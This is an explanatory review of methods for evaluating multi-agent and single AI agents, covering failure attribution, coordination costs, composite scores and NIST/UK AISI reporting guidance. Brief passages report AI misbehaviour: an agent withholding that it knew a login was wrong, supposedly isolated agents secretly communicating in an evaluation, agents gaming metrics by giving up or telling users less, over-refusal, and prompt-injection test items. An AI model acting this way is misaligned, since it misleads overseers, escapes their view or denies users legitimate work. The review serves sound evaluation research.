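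Both figures probably overstate how many failures come from communication. The most common failure type in the misalignment category is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without teammates. Without this type, the category's share of failures falls from 32.3% to about 19%. Only 2.75% of failures involved an agent withholding information or ignoring another agent's input.

In one such case, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the team kept failing to log in.

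Different kinds of teams also fail in different ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their information private. Step repetition, the most common failure in MAST, doesn't arise in the same form among these agents because MAST's definition depends on a shared process. Some of their other failures have no MAST equivalent, such as never discovering that a teammate has a needed ability.

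Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix failures in ChatDev, a multi-agent system whose agents play roles in a software company. With the same underlying model, giving the chief executive agent the final say raised task success by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. This is good evidence that team design matters, but weaker evidence for their view that better models won't be enough, because they didn't repeat the test with much better models.

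### Who&When: naming the agent and the step at fault

To fix a team of agents, a developer needs to know which agent made the mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 agent teams working on GAIA and AssistantBench questions. The dataset labels each failure with its "decisive error".

Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

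$$(i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)}\ t \quad \text{such that } Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

Three experts judged this from the logs. Zhang and colleagues describe no reruns to test the experts' judgments. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the decisive errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it saw a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the error. The table averages their results over two types of team and over runs with and without access to the correct answer.

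| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 53.5% and the 14.2% to "the best method", but the figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent but was worse than guessing for finding the step. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

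The methods were more useful when their verdicts were combined across many failures. For Magentic-One, the only hand-designed team in the dataset, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could learn which agent to improve first, even though the verdicts on individual runs were often wrong.

Newer methods do better. *StepFinder* (2026), which uses a small dedicated model instead of asking a language model, improved on the step-by-step method by over 200% on Magentic-One's logs. If the baseline was the 7% to 9% that Zhang and colleagues measured, StepFinder found the right step at least 21% of the time. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported the best step accuracy of the methods it compared, on both parts of the dataset. Every method still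 identified the right agent much more often than the right step.

*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs labelled with causes that are known rather than judged. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the cases where the run then failed. Real failed runs, however, often contain several mistakes by several agents, and an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

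### What teamwork costs

Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead more directly. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and allows some direct messages between the other agents.

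With $T$ as the number of turns (one round of reasoning and response) and $S$ as the success rate, their main measures are:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{team}}-T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}}\times 100\% \qquad\qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{S_{\text{team}}}{T_{\text{team}}/T_{\text{single}}}$$

$$\text{message density} = \frac{\text{messages between agents}}{T_{\text{team}}} \qquad\qquad \text{error amplification} = \frac{1-S_{\text{team}}}{1-S_{\text{single}}}$$

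Redundancy is the average similarity between the agents' outputs. To compute it, Kim and colleagues convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $e_i$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ agents:

$$R = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

The table gives their averages, except for the row on error amplification, which follows from the success rates.

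| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | none | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
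| Error amplification | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

All three kinds of communicating team sent about 11 messages per task (turns multiplied by message density), so the hybrid team used its extra turns for something other than extra messages. Overhead also measures more than communication, since independent teams send no messages but have an overhead of 58%.

Independent agents scored 0.48 for redundancy without communicating, almost the same as agents that debated. Much of the similarity probably comes from working on the same task, so high redundancy doesn't show that agents are repeating each other's messages.

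Kim and colleagues also report a different kind of error amplification, which they estimate from the tokens in the run logs as 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. They define it as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, but they also report that independent teams had no coordination failures, so the 17.2 is hard to interpret. It can't mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes, because single agents already fail more than half the time. The ratio of failure rates is a safer measure.

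### When teams beat single agents at equal budget

The overall averages hide large differences between tasks. In the table, the figures marked "about" come from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
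| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Centralised teams did better than independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, which suggests communicating through an orchestrator usually helps a team. But centralised teams clearly beat a single agent only on Finance Agent. On PlanCraft, splitting the task among independent agents lowered the score by about 40 points, and adding an orchestrator recovered only 11 of them. This comparison may overstate the benefit of communication, because an independent team that voted on its answers might have done better than one that just joined them together.

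Financial research suits a team because its parts don't depend on each other. One agent can read the news while another reads a company's filings and a third looks at its operations. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each action depends on the one before. Debate also gave small gains on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

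The token budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim and colleagues matched the tokens available for reasoning, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, with almost the same success rate, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Those extra tokens could explain part of the teams' gains over single agents. The teams' losses are still convincing because they happened despite the extra tokens.

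Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits most of the table, but the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The rule depends on how the effect of team size changes with the single agent's success rate, and they accept that this pattern is only tentative after adjusting for the small number of benchmarks (six). The significant result they cite as confirmation (p = 0.004) shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents.

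They also conclude that tasks with many tools are bad for teams, but their estimate supports the opposite conclusion. The estimate for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is negative, which means that, other things being equal, more efficient arrangements such as single agents did relatively worse as the number of tools rose. Workbench has the most tools of the six benchmarks (16), and a decentralised team did slightly better there than a single agent.

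*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a stricter test on questions that require combining several facts. With the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams consistently. The paper's explanation uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. If $A$ is the answer, $C$ is everything an agent has read and $M$ is a message written from $C$ alone, then:

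$$I(A;M) \le I(A;C)$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information one variable gives about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so every handover between agents can lose information. A single agent avoids this loss only if it can make good use of everything it has read, so a team could still do better when the material is too long for one agent to handle well.

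### Benchmarks that score the messages

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure communication itself. *MASBench* (2026) counts the tokens in messages between agents, excluding their private reasoning, and calculates the task score per 1,000 message tokens. A team that scores 60 with 3,000 tokens has an efficiency of 20, and one that scores 40 with 1,000 tokens has an efficiency of 40. Like cost per success, this measure can favour a weak team that uses few resources, so it should be reported with the task score.

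Cost per agent can also mislead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. But total token use, which determines the bill, kept rising as teams grew beyond that size.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) gives each agent part of the data and requires all of them to submit the right answer. It reports a success rate $S$, a partial score $P$ for the quality of the agents' answers, and a communication density. With $m_i$ as the number of messages that agent $i$ sends:

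$$D = \frac{\sum_{i} m_i}{N(N-1)}$$

A density of 1 means one message for every ordered pair of agents. The paper attributes the gap $P-S$ to poor reasoning rather than poor communication, but a missing message alone can also produce it. If three of four agents get the right answer and the fourth never receives the data it needs, $P$ can be 0.75 while $S$ is 0.

Reading the messages on tasks where the ideal answer is known is a better way to separate these causes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) checks whether a message left out essential information, an agent never sent it, or the receiver misused it. In one task, two agents each know the type of one connector and must work out whether the connectors fit together. Each agent alone puts the chance of a fit at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging only these probabilities but can work out the answer by exchanging the connector types,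 and a count of messages would be the same in both cases.

Researchers also need to check successful runs for communication failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts these failures into types but analyzes only runs with wrong answers, so it can't show whether the same failures are rarer when a team succeeds.

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) comes closest to testing whether messages help. Agents try to learn unknown mathematical functions and may share what they find. The researchers count the messages, record whether other agents retrieved them, and label what each part of a message does. They then compare the agents' predictions with those from matched runs in isolation. An agent's score on a function depends on its mean squared error (MSE) over 4,096 new inputs:

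$$s = \frac{1}{1+\text{MSE}}$$

Predicting zero every time earns a score of 0.5, and perfect predictions earn 1. If agents average 0.80 with messages and 0.70 in isolation, being able to communicate raises their score by 0.10, however many messages they sent.

This comparison is valid only if the isolated agents do not communicate. METR (2026) found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

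## Combining several measures, and the case for a single score

Researchers who have measured success, cost and rule-breaking still have to decide which agent is better. They can average the measures, set a threshold for each one, plot a Pareto frontier, or report each measure separately. The same results can lead to different winners depending on the method.

This example uses three hypothetical agents. A success counts as clean if the agent also broke no rules and told the user nothing false, as in Cao and colleagues' gated score.

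| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Clean share of successes | Clean success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $4 | 60% | 48% | $5.00 |
| B | 70% | $1 | 70% | 49% | $1.43 |
| C | 65% | $2 | 95% | 62% | $3.08 |

Agent A has the highest success rate, B has the lowest cost per success, and C does best on clean success, so each developer could truthfully advertise its agent as the best of the three.

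### Averages and their hidden weights

Averaging dollars and percentages requires a common scale. The usual choice is min-max scaling, which gives the worst agent in the comparison 0, the best 1, and the others proportional values in between. B's success rate is a third of the way from C's 65% to A's 80%, so B gets 0.33 for success. With equal weights for success, cost per task and clean share, A averages 0.33, B 0.54 and C 0.56, so C narrowly ranks first.

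If A drops out of the comparison, B beats C by 0.67 to 0.33, even though neither agent has changed. B is the better of the two on success and cost, so it now gets 1 for both, while C gets 1 only for its clean share.

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, uses min-max scaling for two of the five parts of CLEAR, a score for agents that companies use:

$$\text{CLEAR} = w_C C + w_L L + w_E E + w_A A + w_R R$$

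$C$ and $L$ are the scaled cost and latency (response time), presumably inverted so that cheap, fast agents score high. $E$ is the success rate, $A$ measures safety and compliance with policy, and $R$ is the chance that eight runs in a row succeed. The weights sum to 1 and default to 0.2 each. Mehta suggests weights of 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for compliance in financial services, and 0.35 for latency in customer-facing work.

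Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks. The last column below applies the default weights to the published figures.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Latency | Policy adherence | Eight successes in a row | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 |
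| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 |

Even with equal weights, cost could change the composite about 18 times as much as success could. Success rates differed by only 5.4 points, so they could change it by at most 0.011. Cost is scaled to fill the whole range from 0 to 1, so it could change the composite by 0.2. Reflexion has the highest success rate and the lowest composite. Success would need more than about 93% of the total weight for Reflexion to overtake Domain-Tuned, assuming the other measures shared the rest equally.

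Mehta reports that CLEAR predicts "production success" much better than the success rate does, with correlations of 0.83 for CLEAR and 0.41 for the success rate. But these are correlations with readiness ratings that fifteen people who lead AI deployments gave the agents' results, not with outcomes in production, and *AgentStripes* (2026) describes the finding in those terms. The two correlations can't come from comparing the six agents with each other. Across those agents, the equal-weight composite and the success rate have a correlation of −0.80, so if the composite had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings, the success rate's correlation with them would have to be negative. The reported correlations may come from individual tasks instead, in which case they are weak evidence that CLEAR picks the right agent.

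*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) defends equal weights for a general overview of products, but recommends that a company choosing a product set its own weights. The company can do this by comparing the measures in pairs and deciding which of each pair matters more. The framework also relies on people to rate products on nine dimensions. Raters who like a product may give it high marks for everything (a halo effect), in which case the nine scores contain little more information than one.

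A simple average can still weight individual measures unevenly. In the overall reliability score from Rabanser and colleagues, the Brier score, which rates the agent's stated confidence, gets a third of the total weight because it is the only measure of predictability, while outcome consistency gets a ninth.

They leave safety out so that the average doesn't hide rare but severe violations, and calculate it separately, as one minus the chance of a violation times its average severity:

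$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

An agent that did something catastrophic (severity 1) in 1% of runs would have a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth part of the average, those runs would lower the average by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint that good scores elsewhere can't offset. But their separate safety score doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from more frequent minor violations. An agent with minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of runs would also score 0.99, so readers need to see how severe the violations were.

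### Distance from an ideal agent

With an average, a strength on one measure can fully make up for a weakness on another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, use a score that penalizes large weaknesses more heavily. Their engine, A²E, compares scaffolds running the same model. With $t$ as a scaffold's token use and $s$ as its success rate, both rescaled across the scaffolds in the comparison:

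$$d = \sqrt{t^2 + (1-s)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from an ideal scaffold that has the lowest token use and the highest success rate. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

With cost in place of tokens, B scores 0.53, A 0.29 and C 0.25. Replacing success with clean success moves C from last place to first, with scores of 0.76 for C, 0.34 for B and 0 for A. The formula also ignores the size of some gaps. If the most successful agent is also the most expensive, it always scores 0.29, whether it costs 1% more than the others or 100 times as much.

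Wang and colleagues tested nine scaffolds with GPT-5.6-sol. CrewAI had the best distance score on DeepSearchQA, a web research benchmark, but the lowest success rate on τ-bench, 35.3% compared with 84.7% for the Claude SDK. The DeepSearchQA result is weak evidence of quality, because all nine scaffolds scored between 56.4% and 58.1% on the benchmark's official measure, while their token use varied almost tenfold. If the distance score used that measure, a difference of less than two points counted as much as the entire difference in token use.

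### Minimum requirements and frontiers

A company can avoid trading one measure against another by setting a threshold for each. If it requires a success rate of at least 60%, a cost of at most $3 and a clean share of at least 90%, only C qualifies. If it lowers the required clean share to 70%, B qualifies too, and the company needs another way to choose between them. If it raises the required success rate to 75%, no agent qualifies.

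Minimums make the most sense for failures that a company can't accept at all. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring a certain level of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work. For critical work, Mehta requires at least an 80% chance of eight successes in a row, and none of the six agents meets that standard.

A Pareto frontier needs no weights or minimums, but it depends on which measures are included. If the measures are success and cost, C is off the frontier because B succeeds more often and costs less. If they are clean success and cost, C is on the frontier and A is off it because B and C both have more clean successes than A and cost less. If they are success, cost and clean share, all three agents are on the frontier, so it rules out none of them.

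Mehta's frontier contains mistakes. It includes ReAct-GPT-o3, although Domain-Tuned beats that agent on every measure. Mehta also says that Plan-Execute dominates Reflexion, but Reflexion has a higher success rate and better policy adherence. By the usual definition, both Reflexion and ReAct-GPT4 belong on the frontier.

### Profiles without a total

A profile lists the measures separately, so it can preserve differences that an average would hide or even reverse. Wang and colleagues describe two failed attempts to make a Python package work with a newer version of NumPy. With Google's ADK scaffold, the agent ran six commands to inspect the files and never started the repair. With LangGraph, it repaired, built and installed the package and checked an example from the documentation, but ran out of time before running the tests.

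Both runs scored zero for success. The ADK run scored 0.2 for planning and 1.0 for valid tool calls. The LangGraph run scored 1.0 for planning but 0 for tool calls, because its last command was malformed. Averaging the planning and tool-call scores would rank the ADK run, which repaired nothing, above the LangGraph run, which nearly finished, by 0.6 to 0.5.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested eight models to see how much the choice of measure matters. In 684 described situations, the models had to choose the right next move, such as acting, asking or refusing. They also had to label what went wrong in 400 short trajectories. Another 258 items contained malicious instructions in a document or a tool's output, and one measure was how often the model still went ahead with the user's harmless request.

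| Model | Right next move | Right failure label | Went ahead with harmless request | Same, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 27.9% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 88.5% | 78.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90.9% | 81.8% | 98.4% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89.2% | 92.7% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.0% | 89.5% | 40.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.0% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 72.9% |
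| Ministral 3 14B | 85.8% | 90.5% | 7.8% | 57.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 60.3% |

Haiku 4.5 came first on two measures but seventh on the third because it refused too many harmless requests. An equally weighted average of the first three columns would put Gemma 4 first, although it leads in none of them.

The last column comes from a version of the prompt that didn't identify the instructions as malicious or list the possible answers. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 mini fell from first place to sixth, so the wording of the question affected the ranking as much as the choice of measure did.

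The test is weak evidence about the models themselves. The models judged written descriptions and never acted as agents. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the items and the correct answers, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri had no human-checked set of items. The two Claude models scored highest at choosing the next move, perhaps partly because they share Opus 4.7's habits. Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn against using the results to rank models.

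### The case for a single score

A success rate gives developers a clear target, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who changes an agent's instructions can run the benchmark and keep the change if the score rises. With twelve measures, most changes would improve some and worsen others, and someone would have to decide each time whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

A single score that everyone agrees on in advance also makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. Suppose two agents are equally good and a researcher compares them on twelve independent measures, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The chance of finding at least one false difference is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, compared with 5% for a single measure.

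Success rates are also comparatively cheap to measure, because a program can often decide whether a run passed, while judging the agent's conduct usually takes a person or another model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

The other common argument, that a single score avoids disputes over weights, is less convincing because a success rate also has weights. It gives cost and rule-breaking a weight of zero and treats every failure as equally bad, but people argue about these weights less because nobody has to write them down.

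A buyer can get a single score without ignoring the other measures by putting a price on each outcome. Suppose a clean success is worth $10 to a company, a failure is worth nothing and a success with a violation is worth $x$. For an agent with success rate $s$, clean share $k$ and cost per task $c$:

$$\text{value per task} = 10\,s\,k + x\,s\,(1-k) - c$$

B is the best choice if $x$ is more than about $1.55, and C is best if it is less. A is best only if a success with a violation is worth far more than a clean one. The company only has to agree on whether a success with a violation is worth more than $1.55, rather than on abstract weights. Guo and colleagues also call for evaluation that considers value as well as task success. But such a score suits one buyer, and readers of a public leaderboard would put many different prices on the same outcomes.

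### What extra measures cost

Some extra measures take little extra work, because anyone who keeps the logs can count tokens, steps and errors without running the agent again. A²E stores its runs in a database so that researchers can later apply new measures to old runs.

Measuring reliability costs much more. Rabanser and colleagues' protocol requires at least a dozen runs of each task instead of one, including runs with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. One pass through GAIA with a leading model can cost $2,829 before caching, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). A dozen passes at that price would cost about $34,000.

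Measures that depend on a judge also include the judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of clean successes and misses 20% of successes with violations. A's measured clean success rate would rise from 48% to 52% and B's from 49% to 51%, so A would overtake B. C's would fall from 62% to 59%. A gains the most because it has the most successes with violations, some of which the judge counts as clean.

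### How developers could game each measure

Any measure can become misleading once developers optimise for it. Success rates reward guessing and cheating, but the alternatives have weaknesses too:

- **Cost per run** falls if the agent gives up early on hard tasks.
- **Consistency** rises if the agent stops attempting tasks that it solves only some of the time, because failing every run counts as perfectly consistent.
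- **Robustness to rewording** is the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the ordinary success rate, so doing worse on ordinary tasks raises it. An agent that scores 60% normally and 48% after rewording gets 0.80. If its normal score fell to 50%, it would get 0.96.
- **Clean share** rises if the agent tells customers less, including things they need to know.

Methods of combining measures also have loopholes. A developer can raise a composite score by improving whichever component is easiest, or improve an agent's rank under min-max scaling by adding a weak competitor to the comparison. Setting a minimum score on a measure encourages developers to aim just above it. An ordinary Pareto frontier of cost and success rate always includes the cheapest agent, however rarely it succeeds.

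Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. Publishing the measures side by side gives some protection, because many ways of gaming one measure make another worse. Giving up on difficult tasks, for example, raises consistency but lowers the success rate. Developers can also keep some measures out of training and out of decisions about which version to release, so that they remain useful as checks.

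### Reporting guidance from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models and agents. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators analyse uncertainty, document their settings, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals. The draft also lists releasing transcripts of runs as an emerging practice.

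The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They also wanted reports to include the variation between runs, the worst outcomes and how failures vary in severity. They were recommending their own framework, but information about severity would fix the problem with their safety score. They asked that claims specify whether a person will check the agent's work, since a 90% success rate may be fine for an assistant but inadequate for an agent working alone.

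NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common evaluation reports may confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. To deal with cheating, NIST suggests reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes in tasks and standardising what agents may do. In August the agency proposed a way for organisations to build their own assessments from a set of tests, each tied to something they want to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests", so the proposal is closer to a profile than to a universal score.

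The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document in July. That document (NAAIMES, 2026) offers little help with combining measures because it excludes both agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft, a protocol from METR and the work of Rabanser and colleagues.

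UK AISI gives more specific advice in its account of the network's joint exercise in testing agents. It considers an agent's trajectory as important as the outcome and recommends going beyond pass or fail. It advises evaluators to define types of failure that don't overlap, give guidance for ambiguous cases and stress-test the instructions they give to an LLM judge.
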